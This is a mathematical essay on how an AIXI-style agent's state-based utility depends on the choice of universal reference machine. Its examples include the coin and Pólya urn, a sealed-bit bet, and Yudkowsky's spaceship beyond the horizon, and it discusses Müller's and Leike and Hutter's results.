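One program begins by choosing a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At each step it then returns 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, like a coin of unknown bias. Another program simulates Pólya's urn. It begins with two balls, one marked 1 and one marked 0. At each step it draws a ball at random, returns its mark, and puts the ball back along with a new ball of the same mark. Neither program uses the agent's actions, so the two are equivalent if they give every string of percepts the same probability.

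After $n$ steps, $k$ of which returned a 1, the urn holds $n+2$ balls, and $k+1$ of them are marked 1. The probability that the next percept is a 1 is therefore $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

For the coin we have to average over $\theta$. A particular string with $k$ ones among $n$ percepts has probability

$$\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta\;=\;\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of strings of length $n$ with $k$ ones. Multiplying by $\binom{n}{k}$ shows that every number of ones from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. Jacobs and Staton (2020), in *De Finetti's Construction as a Categorical Limit*, give the example of five heads in seven tosses, which has probability 1/8. The probability that the next percept is a 1 is the probability of the string with a 1 added, divided by the probability of the string without it:

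$$\frac{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}{(n+2)\binom{n+1}{k+1}}\;=\;\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The two programs therefore make the same prediction after every history. For example, the urn returns 1, 1, 0 with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the integral for this string is also 1/12.

In *The Beta-Bernoulli process and algebraic effects*, Staton, Stein and colleagues (2018) wrote both processes as code modules. A user can start a process and request its next value, but cannot inspect its state. The urn module's state is a pair of whole numbers, and the coin module's state is a real number. The modules have "the same observable behaviour", but anyone who could look into the urn, or ask precise questions about the real number, could tell them apart.

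An ordinary computer can run the coin program even though $\theta$ has infinitely many digits. To toss the coin, it compares $\theta$ with a fresh random number, digit by digit, until the two differ. It generates the digits of $\theta$ only as it needs them and never changes them afterward. The first binary digit of $\theta$ shows whether the bias is above or below 1/2.

In both programs the share of 1s approaches a limit, and every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the coin program this limit is the hidden bias, which early percepts give evidence about but do not affect. In the urn program each draw changes the odds of the next, and the starting state, one ball of each kind, favours no particular limit. If utility depends on whether the hidden bias is above 1/2, the readout can use the bias variable in the coin program. In the urn program it must either fail or use a substitute,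 such as the current proportion of balls marked 1, which can be above 1/2 at one step and below it a few steps later.

A sequence is exchangeable if the probability of a string depends only on how many times each symbol occurs. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about such sequences. As *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) puts it, every exchangeable sequence "can be viewed as" independent draws from a single unknown distribution. The urn's percepts are exchangeable, and their unknown distribution is the coin with bias $\theta$, so the theorem might seem to favour the coin.

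Jacobs and Staton consider all processes that have internal states and produce exchangeable sequences of two symbols. They prove that every such process translates into the coin in exactly one way, which makes the coin canonical among them.

But the translation turns an urn with one ball of each kind into a uniform probability distribution over biases. The utility function would need a particular bias, which the urn's state does not contain. Prediction does not require that value. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) notes that a purely predictive approach can do without any model of underlying parameters. De Finetti's theorem shows that the percepts are consistent with a hidden bias, but they could still have come from an urn.

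### Why a mixture has no unique components

The coin program amounts to a mixture of infinitely many programs, each with a known bias. The urn program gives the same probabilities without being divided into biases. The same distribution can also be divided much more finely, so that each component is a single infinite sequence of percepts. *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1997) uses this process to illustrate that a probability distribution generally has infinitely many such representations.

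They argue that the division into biases is nevertheless the natural one, because it meets two conditions. The first, learnability, requires that an observer of the percepts eventually predict almost as well as someone who knows the true component. Single sequences fail this condition, because nobody learns to predict the next toss as well as someone who already knows the whole sequence. The second condition is that each component must follow a pattern, so that for someone who knows the component, the early percepts make no difference to forecasts of the distant future. The undivided process fails this condition, because a long run of 1s raises the probability of a 1 at all later steps.

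Jackson and colleagues prove that a division meeting both conditions exists for a broad class of processes, and that any two such divisions are equivalent in the long run, though they can differ in the short run. For example, one can treat an endless series of fair coin tosses as a single component, or as two equally weighted components that give heads on the first toss with probability 2/3 and 1/3, respectively, and are fair afterward. Both divisions meet the conditions, and in both the overall probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. The conditions therefore do not determine whether the first toss used a biased coin.

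A stricter limit on the components does give a unique answer. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, discuss stationary processes, whose probabilities do not depend on when observation begins. Each has exactly one division into ergodic components, which are stationary processes whose probabilities match their long-run frequencies. Requiring stationarity rules out the biased first toss, since a component with a special first step is not stationary. It also rules out any world that undergoes a lasting, one-off change, but the universal mixture has to include such worlds. Even where the division applies, it identifies only probability laws, such as a coin of bias 0.7, and not the programs that produce the tosses.

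The universal mixture has no comparable restriction on its components. Wood and colleagues allow any positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below, provided they add up to at most 1. They also observe that an algorithm can approximate the whole mixture $\xi$ from below. The mixture is therefore one of the semimeasures on its own list of components, and we can write

$$\xi\;=\;0.01\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i\;+\;0.99\,\xi$$

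where $w_i$ is the original weight of the semimeasure $\nu_i$. The right-hand side is again a universal mixture with positive weights, and it makes exactly the same predictions. Yet every component other than $\xi$ itself now has a hundredth of its former weight. The remaining weight has gone to a hypothesis that generates percepts with the probabilities of the whole mixture, much as the urn generates them with the probabilities of the mixture of coins.

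The predictions set an upper limit on each weight. The mixture gives every string $x$ at least the probability $w_i\,\nu_i(x)$ that component $i$ contributes, so $w_i$ is at most $\xi(x)/\nu_i(x)$ for every $x$. But a weight can be arbitrarily close to zero, because other components can supply the rest of the probability.

This freedom extends to reference machines. Wood and colleagues use a construction that turns a mixture into a sum over programs. For any permitted set of weights, at least for sequences without actions, it yields a universal machine on which the codes for each component have exactly the chosen total weight. Two universal machines can therefore assign the same probability to every string of percepts and still differ by a factor of 100 in the weight of a particular law.

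The construction also allows any division of a law's weight among the machines that generate it. One universal machine can assign the code that simulates the coin nine times the weight of the code that simulates the urn, and another can reverse the ratio, while all predictions stay the same.

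## The argument that state-based utility is not invariant

AIXI's choices don't depend on how probability divides among observationally equivalent programs, but the choices of an agent with a state-based utility can. Two such agents may therefore act differently only because their designers picked different reference machines, and no observation would make them agree.

### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

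1. The readout varies within an equivalence class, so two observationally equivalent programs can have different utilities for the same actions.
2. Equivalent programs give every history the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
3. This ratio depends on the reference machine.
4. No reference machine is privileged over all the others.

The designer's choice of utility function determines whether the utility read from a program's state varies between equivalent programs. It varies if the function depends on something the observations don't reveal, such as a bit in a sealed box. A function that depends only on the history of actions and observations gives the same utility for all equivalent programs, since they produce the same history from the same actions.

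The constant ratio follows from Bayes' rule. If $p$ and $q$ are equivalent, then after any history $h$ that they fit,

$$\frac{P(p\mid h)}{P(q\mid h)}\;=\;\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}\,P(h\mid p)}{2^{-\ell(q)}\,P(h\mid q)}\;=\;2^{\ell(q)-\ell(p)}$$

because $P(h\mid p)$ and $P(h\mid q)$ are equal and cancel. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive this way of updating from a condition they call time consistency. Roughly, an agent that has settled on a prediction should not change the rest of it when the first part comes true. They show that relative belief in the hypotheses not yet contradicted must then stay the same.

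Sunehag and Hutter also illustrate how weights depend on a code. A closed box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. One binary code uses its first digit to separate fruit from vegetables and a second digit to separate apples from oranges. Treating each digit as a coin flip gives the carrot probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. A code with a separate letter for each object gives all three 1/3. They concede that there is "still a very wide choice of representations", and narrow it to codes that run on a universal machine. Such a code gives every object at least a constant multiple of the weight that any other computable code gives it. But the constant can be small, so the ratios between weights can still change a lot. Opening the box would correct for a bad choice of code, but that is impossible if the box is sealed.

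### Expected utility by equivalence class

In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Mennen also writes the agent's decision as a choice among whole policies, and this form is easy to regroup. Equivalent programs return the same percepts, so a policy $\pi$ takes the same actions with every member of an equivalence class $C$. Call this action sequence $a^{\pi C}$. Let $W(C)$ be the total weight of the class, and let $s_p=2^{-\ell(p)}/W(C)$ be the within-class weight of its member $p$. For any policy that agrees with the actions taken so far, the expected utility after history $h$ is

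$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid h,\pi]\;=\;\sum_{C} P(C\mid h)\;\sum_{p\in C}s_p\,u(p,a^{\pi C})$$

$P(C\mid h)$ is $W(C)$ divided by the total weight of the classes that fit $h$, or zero if $C$ doesn't fit $h$. Multiplying $P(C\mid h)$ by $s_p$ gives the probability of program $p$, so the formula only rearranges Mennen's.

Evidence changes only the class probabilities $P(C\mid h)$. It rules out either every program in a class or none of them, so the weights within each class keep their prior values. If evidence makes the agent almost certain of one class, and its utility varies within that class, its decisions depend almost entirely on those prior weights.

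For programs that make random choices, $P(C\mid h)$ also includes the probability that the class gives to $h$, but the within-class weights are still fixed. The average utility under a single program can change, because percepts can be evidence about its hidden choices. For example, a long run of 1s makes a high bias more likely if the world is the coin program, but it doesn't change the odds between the coin and the urn.

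Statisticians face the same problem when their data cannot determine the quantity they want to know. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) considers a policy tested in one population and proposed for another. If the effect is 2 in the study population and differs from that by at most 1 in the target population, the target effect lies between 1 and 3. More data from the study population will not narrow this range, because every value in it gives those data the same probability. Within the range, a Bayesian's conclusions come from the prior. The analyst could at least run another study in the target population, but an agent facing equivalent programs has no experiment that would distinguish them.

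### Exchanging the codes of two programs

As with the coin and the urn, two machines can agree on every prediction and still assign different odds to equivalent programs. A direct proof, which also covers actions, starts with a reference machine $U$ and two programs $p$ and $q$ that are equivalent on it. A second machine $V$ works like $U$, except that it runs $p$ as $U$ runs $q$, and $q$ as $U$ runs $p$.

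1. $V$ accepts the same codes as $U$. The set of codes is therefore still prefix-free, and each code has the same length and weight as before.
2. $V$ returns the same percepts as $U$ for every code and every action sequence. This is obvious for all codes except $p$ and $q$. Given $p$, the new machine returns $U(q,a_{1:t})$, which equals $U(p,a_{1:t})$ because the programs are equivalent. The same holds for $q$.
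3. The two universal mixtures are therefore equal, term by term, for every history.
4. $V$ is universal, because it can imitate the percepts of every machine that $U$ can imitate. It can imitate their internal states too. Every machine has infinitely many codes on $U$, and the exchange affects only those codes that are beginnings of $p$ or $q$, of which there are finitely many.
5. The computation that had weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ now has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and the other computation has gained or lost weight correspondingly. Their odds are reversed.

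The invariance theorem limits how far weights can move between two given machines, but it permits this reversal.

The proof establishes more than was intended, because $U$ and $V$ are the same function from codes and actions to percepts and differ only in how they compute it. Even completely specifying the reference machine as a function therefore does not fix the within-class weights. Its inner workings must also be specified.

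### A bet on the sealed bit

Suppose the world contains a sealed box containing one bit. On $U$, the program in which the bit is 0 has length 100, and the equivalent program in which it is 1 has length 103. The odds are $2^{-100}:2^{-103}$, or 8 to 1 in favour of 0. The agent bets on the bit, and its utility is 1 if the bet is right and 0 if wrong. The agent receives the same percept either way, so it never learns the result.

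| Machine | Length with bit 0 | Length with bit 1 | Odds of 0 to 1 | Expected utility of betting on 0 | Expected utility of betting on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 100 | 103 | 8:1 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| $V$ | 103 | 100 | 1:8 | 1/9 | 8/9 |

The agent bets on 0 if its designer chose $U$ and on 1 if its designer chose $V$. It would make the same bet even if it first observed the world for a million steps. Preferring the simpler program does not help either, because which program is simpler depends on which of the two machines is used.

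A real equivalence class has infinitely many members, since anyone can lengthen a program with instructions that do nothing. Exchanging one pair of codes might therefore not reverse the odds of the bit. But any member with bit 0 is equivalent to any member with bit 1, so we can exchange as many pairs as we like. We can pair the $n$ heaviest programs with bit 0 with the $n$ heaviest with bit 1, in order of weight, and exchange the codes within each pair. The total weight of the remaining programs shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so we can bring the total odds as close to an exact reversal as we want. The list of exchanged codes is finite, so a machine can store it, even though no algorithm can recognize equivalent programs in general.

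### When the choice stays the same

Changing the within-class weights does not always change what the agent does. Suppose one program's box holds a happy city and the other's holds an unhappy one, and the agent can't affect either. For any given weights, the cities then add the same amount to the expected utility of every policy, so changing the weights doesn't change how the policies rank.

Unequal stakes can also keep the agent's choice the same on both machines. If a correct bet on 1 is worth 10 and a correct bet on 0 is still worth 1, the agent bets on 1 with either machine. On $U$ the expected utilities are 10/9 for betting on 1 and 8/9 for betting on 0, and on $V$ they are 80/9 and 1/9. But we can make the probability of a 1 as small as we like by giving the heaviest programs with bit 1 very long codes and giving their short codes to programs with bit 0, so on some machine betting on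 0 is better. Within a single class, an action remains optimal after every such exchange only if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every member.

Even this is not enough when several classes are still possible. Imagine that the agent must move a lever up or down and that two classes fit the evidence:

- The first has probability 0.2. In all its members, moving the lever up benefits a hidden city, but the benefit is 1 in one program and 100 in another.
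- The second has probability 0.8, and moving the lever down is worth 10 in all its members.

Moving the lever down has an expected utility of 8. If the program with the small benefit has 8/9 of the first class's weight, the average benefit in that class is 12, and moving the lever up has an expected utility of 2.4. If the weights within the class are reversed, the average benefit is 89, and moving the lever up has an expected utility of 17.8. The choice of machine therefore determines which action has the higher expected utility, even though the same action is better under every program within a class. Evidence can help here because it can show which of the two classes contains the true world.

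### Whether any machine is privileged

The usual defence of an arbitrary reference machine is that the choice soon stops mattering. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write that the choice matters only for short sequences, because predictions become independent of the machine as the data grow. They suggest prepending existing knowledge to the data, up to the whole of science, so that the sequence is never short.

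In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls this the convergence reply. Neth contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones, on which a string of zeros that later switches to ones is simpler than a string of all zeros. A gruesome machine makes strange predictions at first, and more data corrects them. But Neth argues that the reply can be used only for ideal, uncomputable Solomonoff prediction, since computable approximations to it do not always converge.

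The reply fails for within-class weights even in the ideal case. $U$ and $V$ make identical predictions from the start, so their predictions can't converge any further, yet their odds for the sealed bit remain 8 to 1 and 1 to 8. Prepending scientific knowledge to the data doesn't help either, because in this setting that knowledge is just more percepts.

The alternative is to find a canonical machine, or a canonical probability distribution over machines. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* is a serious attempt to do this. Müller starts with a natural-looking machine and a string of a million random bits, which the machine most likely cannot produce from any short program. A second machine prints this string when its input is 0, and when its input starts with 1, it runs the first machine on the rest. The second machine is also universal, but it assigns the string a probability above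 1/2, whereas the first assigns it about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

The second machine looks contrived, and Müller proposed to measure how contrived a machine is by how hard it is to imitate. The second machine needs one bit of input to imitate the first, while the first needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the second. Müller therefore considered a random walk over machines, in which each step gives the current machine a coin flip as an input bit, which may make it imitate another machine. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural probability for that machine.

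Müller proved that the walk over all universal machines has no such pattern. There is an endless series of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk may follow the series and never return. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but permuting the output strings of all the machines in such a set gives another set that is equally justified. Müller interprets this permutation as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and argues that the same ambiguity will affect every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine.

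Leike and Hutter discuss a simpler requirement, that the chosen machine and some standard machine have short interpreters for each other. As they note, this only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a standard machine.

Müller's theorem rules out one method. The claim that every other method must fail is supported by a symmetry argument but has not been proved, so someone may find a criterion that favours one machine. But a criterion that depends only on what machines output would still not fix the within-class weights. Müller defines a computer as a function from input strings to output strings. If actions are part of the input, $U$ and $V$ are the same computer under this definition, so even if the random walk had succeeded, it would have given no reason to prefer weights of 8 to 1 over 1 to 8.

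### Leaving the weights open

If no within-class weights are justified, an agent could consider every way of dividing each class's weight among its programs and choose the action with the best worst case. Either bet on the sealed bit has a worst case of 0. If the agent can toss a coin to choose its bet, it gets an expected utility of 1/2 whatever the bit is. If it can't, it prefers a guaranteed utility of 0.01 to either bet. Under this rule, $U$ and $V$ lead to the same decision.

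To get this independence, the cautious agent has to break one of Sunehag and Hutter's axioms for consistent betting, that an agent that refuses a bet must be willing to take the other side. The cautious agent refuses a bet that pays 1 if the bit is 0 and loses 1 if the bit is 1, and it also refuses the reverse. Sunehag and Hutter prove from their axioms that an agent must act as if it had a single set of weights over programs. They explicitly allow the agent's loss to depend on exactly which program it names, so their result also applies to bets between equivalent programs.

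Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent change its mind for no good reason when data arrive. In one of Lim's examples, a policy is equally likely to have a harmful effect between −3 and −1 or a beneficial effect between 1 and 3, and the analyst assumes that the average effect is zero. Before any data, approving the policy has a worst-case expected loss of 0. If a study will report the sign of the effect correctly with probability $p$, and the analyst recalculates the worst case after each possible result, the losses average $2p-1$. This is 0.8 for a study that is 90% accurate, so the prospect of better data makes the policy look worse whatever the data show.

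The mismatch arises because the assumption about the average ties the two ranges together, while the recalculation can use a different prior after each result. Lim proves that the mismatch disappears exactly when the analyst's set of priors combines a separate set for each range. An agent that allows every division of every equivalence class meets this condition, but one that considers only the priors of a few reference machines generally does not, because each machine fixes the weights in all classes at once.

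Another question is why the agent should care about the worst case in particular. Wyeth and Hutter apply a similar rule to the missing probability in semimeasures, but acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

### Reward-maximizing agents also depend on the machine

One could object that the argument would also count against AIXI, which depends on its reference machine too. Leike and Hutter show that this dependence can be severe. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions, they construct a machine on which every program begins with $m$ extra bits. The machine uses these bits as a mask and reverses the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. Since all masks are equally likely, the percepts are independent of the actions, and the agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

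Their second construction makes the agent follow any computable policy its designer chooses. It adds a hypothesis that matches the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new mixture gives this hypothesis a weight of $1/2$ and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the value of a policy lies between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so the added hypothesis keeps a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99%. Deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is just under 0.01. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as the expected value of doing so is above 0.01.

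Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent with such a prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value when its expected reward is measured on another machine. The machine that produces the prior need not be very strange in one respect, since a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run on it when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

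So dependence on the machine is not unique to state-based utility. But the dogmatic prior works by making false predictions about what happens if the agent deviates. An agent that deviated and later received a positive reward would rule out the threatening hypothesis at once. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013 by adding exploration to a Bayesian agent. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment in the mixture, whichever machine defines the prior.

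Even if BayesExp explored a world with a sealed box forever, its odds for the bit would stay at 8 to 1 on $U$ and 1 to 8 on $V$. A reward-maximizing agent would behave identically on $U$ and $V$ because the two mixtures are the same. State-based utility therefore adds a new dependence to the one AIXI already has.

The contrast matters less for an agent that never explores. Under a dogmatic prior, odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the threat can last for the agent's whole life, just as the odds for the sealed bit do. Exploration may also be a bad idea. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp takes actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and that an agent can meet BayesExp's standard of success by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters any more. The objection is right that a bad prior can permanently damage either kind of agent, but it does not supply any course of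 action that would correct a within-class weight.

### Carrying a utility function to another machine

The bet on the sealed bit compares two agents that are supposed to have the same utility function. But Mennen's utility function takes a program as input, and the same string of bits can be a different program on a different machine. The comparison therefore needs a rule for translating the function from $U$ to $V$, and the natural rules give different results.

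| Rule | What stays the same | Bet on $U$ | Bet on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By code | The utility of each string of bits | 0 | 0 |
| By state | The utility of each sequence of internal states | 0 | 1 |
| By interpreter | The utility of what $U$ does when it simulates $V$ | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| By history | The averaged utility $\bar u$ calculated on $U$ | 0 | 0 |

If the utility function is carried over by code, the agent behaves the same after the exchange, because every string keeps its length and utility. But the 100-bit code that ran a world with a 0 in the box now runs a world with a 1. The agent still assigns utility 1 to betting on 0 in that world, so it values losing the bet. The result would be worse for two unrelated machines, because a code that simulates a city on one might print zeros on the other.

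The rule by state preserves what the designer cared about, whether the bet matches the bit, and it is the rule that makes the best bet flip. It is easy to apply to $U$ and $V$ because they perform the same computations under different codes, but much harder if one machine writes on tapes and the other updates a grid of cells. A readout such as "the third cell of the work tape" has no obvious counterpart on the grid, so someone has to decide which patterns count as a 1.

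Using an interpreter to supply the missing correspondence replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of an interpreter. To find the utility of a program for $V$, one runs it on $U$ with an interpreter in front and applies the original readout to the result. If the interpreter reproduces the box faithfully, the agent on $V$ bets on 1. But an interpreter has to reproduce only the percepts, so another one could store the negation of the sealed bit and return the same percepts, and the agent would then bet on 0.

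Finally, the designer could calculate the averaged utility $\bar u$ on $U$ and give it to the agent on $V$. The two mixtures are equal and $\bar u$ already contains the odds of 8 to 1 from $U$, so the agent makes the same choices on both machines. The designer could also offset the new weights directly, by multiplying utility by eight in the worlds with a 0 and dividing it by eight in the worlds with a 1, but this treats the prior as part of what the agent values.

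The conclusion that state-based utility is not invariant therefore holds for the rule by state, and for the rule by interpreter when the interpreter preserves the hidden feature. A designer can avoid this result by using codes or averages, but the agent's utility function on the new machine then no longer simply values a correct bet on the bit.

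## Choosing one program by simplicity

A defender of state-based utility can accept that evidence never changes the weights within an equivalence class and still deny that this is a problem. People often have good reasons for beliefs they cannot test. The defender argues that if two programs agree on every possible percept and one is much simpler, the simpler one is more likely to be the world, and that an agent should act on that probability as it would on any other.

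### A ship beyond the horizon

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends beliefs of this kind in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He imagines a spaceship that leaves at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant supercluster. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, no message from the colonists can ever reach Earth once the ship arrives. He asks whether the launch is worth the effort purely for the sake of the people who will live there, or whether the ship will stop existing on the way. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, he says it is true but untestable that such a ship does not suddenly vanish.

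Two programs, Plain and Eraser, fit the story. Plain applies the same laws of physics everywhere. Eraser applies those laws too, but deletes anything that can no longer affect the agent's percepts, whatever the agent does. Both programs predict the same observations, but the colony exists only in Plain. An agent that values the colonists' lives should launch the ship if it gives Plain enough weight.

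Yudkowsky answers that the ship survives, because its disappearance would require an additional law. A program's length measures its code, not the memory it uses, so a billion more galaxies add nothing to the length once the program contains the laws they obey. Eraser, however, needs extra code to work out what can still reach the agent. If that code takes 500 bits, the odds are $2^{500}$ to 1 in favour of Plain, and observations never change them because both programs predict the same ones.

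The essay also distinguishes the "implied invisible" from the "additional invisible". Well-tested laws imply that the ship goes on existing, but not that a monster eats it, so anyone who believes in the monster adds something to the laws. Yudkowsky recommends leaving such additions at their prior probability. Eraser has predicted every experiment as well as Plain has, so the evidence for physics is not evidence against Eraser, and the preference for Plain comes entirely from the prior.

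The distinction does not help with the sealed bit, since the tested laws imply neither a 0 nor a 1. It also does not help with Hibbard's hidden bit $r$ and its negation $w$, because each program's laws imply its own version of the bit and neither program is the other plus an extra law.

Yudkowsky assumes that shorter programs deserve more weight. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, derives this from the seemingly neutral assumption that every program up to some very large length is equally likely to be the one that generates our universe. Bits added after the end of a program do nothing, so a short program has many padded versions. A 100-bit program has 1,024 versions that are 110 bits long, while a 103-bit program has 128. A random 110-bit string is therefore eight times as likely to be a version of the shorter program, which matches the ratio of $2^{-100}$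 to $2^{-103}$. The derivation explains why length should matter, but it counts codes for one machine. If another machine swaps the two programs' codes, the same count favours the program that was longer on the first machine.

Even a very improbable program can determine a decision if the stakes are high enough. Yudkowsky mentions undetectable demons who will torture 3^^^3 people if you ever say the word "Niblick". The number is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, but a few symbols are enough to define it. A program with the demons may therefore be only a few hundred bits longer than one without them, and an agent with unbounded utility would avoid the word. Mennen's agent doesn't have this problem because its utility is bounded. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a program with a probability of $2^{-500}$ can change the expected utility of an action by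 at most $2^{-500}$.

### How large the gap has to be

The odds of $2^{500}$ to 1 belong to one machine, $U$. Suppose that on another machine, $V$, the shortest code for any given world is at most $c$ bits longer or shorter than on $U$. Since one code can grow while the other shrinks, a gap of $G$ bits on $U$ is at least $G-2c$ on $V$. For $c=200$ this gives:

| Gap on $U$ | Smallest possible gap on $V$ | Largest possible gap on $V$ | Does the order survive? |
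|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −397 | 403 | Perhaps not |
| 400 | 0 | 800 | Yes, or a tie |
| 500 | 100 | 900 | Yes |

A gap of 500 bits leaves odds of at least $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) to 1 in favour of Plain. A gap of 3 bits, like the one between the two values of the sealed bit, can become a large one in either direction. Exchanging the codes in that example reaches the bound exactly. It changes each length by 3 bits, so $c=3$, and the gap goes from 3 to $3-2\cdot 3=-3$.

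The same bound applies when the agent adds up the weights of all the programs for each world, because translation with interpreters of up to $c$ bits changes each world's total weight by a factor of at most $2^c$. In both versions, the interpreters used to set $c$ must preserve the states that matter to utility, since an interpreter that reproduced only the percepts could run Plain without the colony. No single $c$ covers all machines. A machine that reverses a gap of 500 bits must differ from $U$ by at least 250 bits for some world, and exchanging the codes of Plain and Eraser produces such a machine.

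Simplicity gives an answer about the ship that holds for a large family of machines, but it does not do so for the sealed bit. The figure of 500 bits is only an assumption, though, and real gaps are hard to measure. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest such program might take a tenth of that, about 16,000 bits. Hutter thinks finding out whether string theory is simpler would take a major effort. The coin and the urn each need only a few lines of code, and the programs for $r$ and $w$ differ by two symbols, so a modest change of machine can reverse their order.

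### A privileged machine

If one universal machine were the right one, even a one-bit difference in length would determine which program is simpler. Müller's random walk over universal machines was meant to supply natural weights for them, but it has no stationary distribution. The proof uses a series of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3,\ldots$ in which $M_i$ reads the next $i$ random bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The chance of moving to the next machine in the series is 1/2 at $M_1$, 3/4 at $M_2$, 7/8 at $M_3$ and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches $M_1$ has at least that chance of never returning to it. If the walk had a stationary distribution, it would return to every machine with certainty.

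The walk does settle on some smaller sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set restarts as the same machine whenever a chosen word occurs in its input. The walk then keeps returning to that machine, which gets a probability of at least $2^{-k}$ if the word has $k$ bits, or at least a quarter for a two-bit word. But someone had to choose the word and the machine, so the weights mostly reflect that choice.

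Even where the walk settles, the weights need not penalize contrived machines much. Müller proves that if machine A needs $k$ bits to imitate machine B, then A is at most $2^k$ times as probable as B. The machine with a million random bits built in needs only one bit to imitate the natural machine it came from. In a set containing both, this guarantees only that the contrived machine is at most twice as probable as the natural one.

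Müller also proves the negative result by symmetry. Suppose that for every machine in a set, the set also contains the machines that print the same outputs under different names. Strings that can exchange names must then be equally probable. Each string can exchange names with infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to more than 1 unless they are all zero. A set this symmetric therefore has no usable weights. Müller illustrates this with the possible states of a gas. One code lists the particles' positions before their velocities, another lists the velocities first, and the gas gives no reason to prefer either order.

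A sealed bit has only two values, so an agent that treated them symmetrically would assign each probability 1/2 and be indifferent between its bets. But if the agent also treated Plain and Eraser symmetrically, as two names, it would assign probability 1/2 to the colony vanishing, and the simplicity argument would no longer apply.

Neth compares the choice of machine to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, and in a language that takes "grue" as basic, "all emeralds are grue" is the simpler hypothesis. Eraser is a similar hypothesis about things out of reach, but no observation can refute it, whereas the grue hypothesis is refuted if the next emerald is green.

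An agent that someone could actually build would need more than a privileged machine, because it could only approximate the universal mixture. Neth's argument that approximations may disagree forever starts from a construction by Hilary Putnam:

1. Take any computable predictor, and build a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely, or 0 if it considers both equally likely.
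2. A program can produce this sequence, because the predictor is computable.
3. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero.
4. Two computable predictors may rule out different sequences in this way. If one of them gives positive probability to something that the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to their drifting towards complete disagreement on the same data.

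The last step uses a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. Neth concludes that a designer would have to justify the choice of approximation as well as the choice of machine.

The approximation can also matter within an equivalence class. Neth describes a simple method that stops the search for short programs after a fixed time. This limit may exclude Plain but keep Eraser, because Plain has to simulate a colony and Eraser, which deletes the ship, does not. A milder method adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If simulating everything beyond the horizon made Plain run a billion times longer, this would add about 30 bits, far less than the 500 that Eraser's extra rule adds. Yudkowsky's verdict therefore holds under a logarithmic penalty for time but may not hold under a fixed limit.

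Subjective Bayesians regard a prior as an agent's personal opinion, so, as Neth notes, lasting disagreement between priors should not surprise them. A designer who takes this view can say that a preference for Plain is an opinion and that someone with a different opinion makes no error. This position is consistent, but the designer must then give up the claim that simplicity singles out one program.

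### The shortest program in each class

Instead of weighing all the members of an equivalence class, an agent could keep only the shortest one, $p_C$, and calculate

$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid h,\pi]\;=\;\sum_C P(C\mid h)\,u(p_C,a^{\pi C})$$

Each behaviour would then have exactly one internal history for any given actions, and there would be no within-class weights to choose.

However, the choice of machine has an all-or-nothing effect when only the shortest program is kept. If the sealed bit is 0 in the shortest program on $U$ and 1 in the shortest program on $V$, odds of 8 to 1 for 0 on $U$ and 1 to 8 on $V$ become certainty of 0 on $U$ and of 1 on $V$. In practice, the shortest program in that class probably has no box at all, since leaving the box out shortens the code without changing any percept. There would then be no bit to read out. The colony stays in the shortest program because simplicity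 is measured by length of code, and Plain has less code than Eraser even though it has more states.

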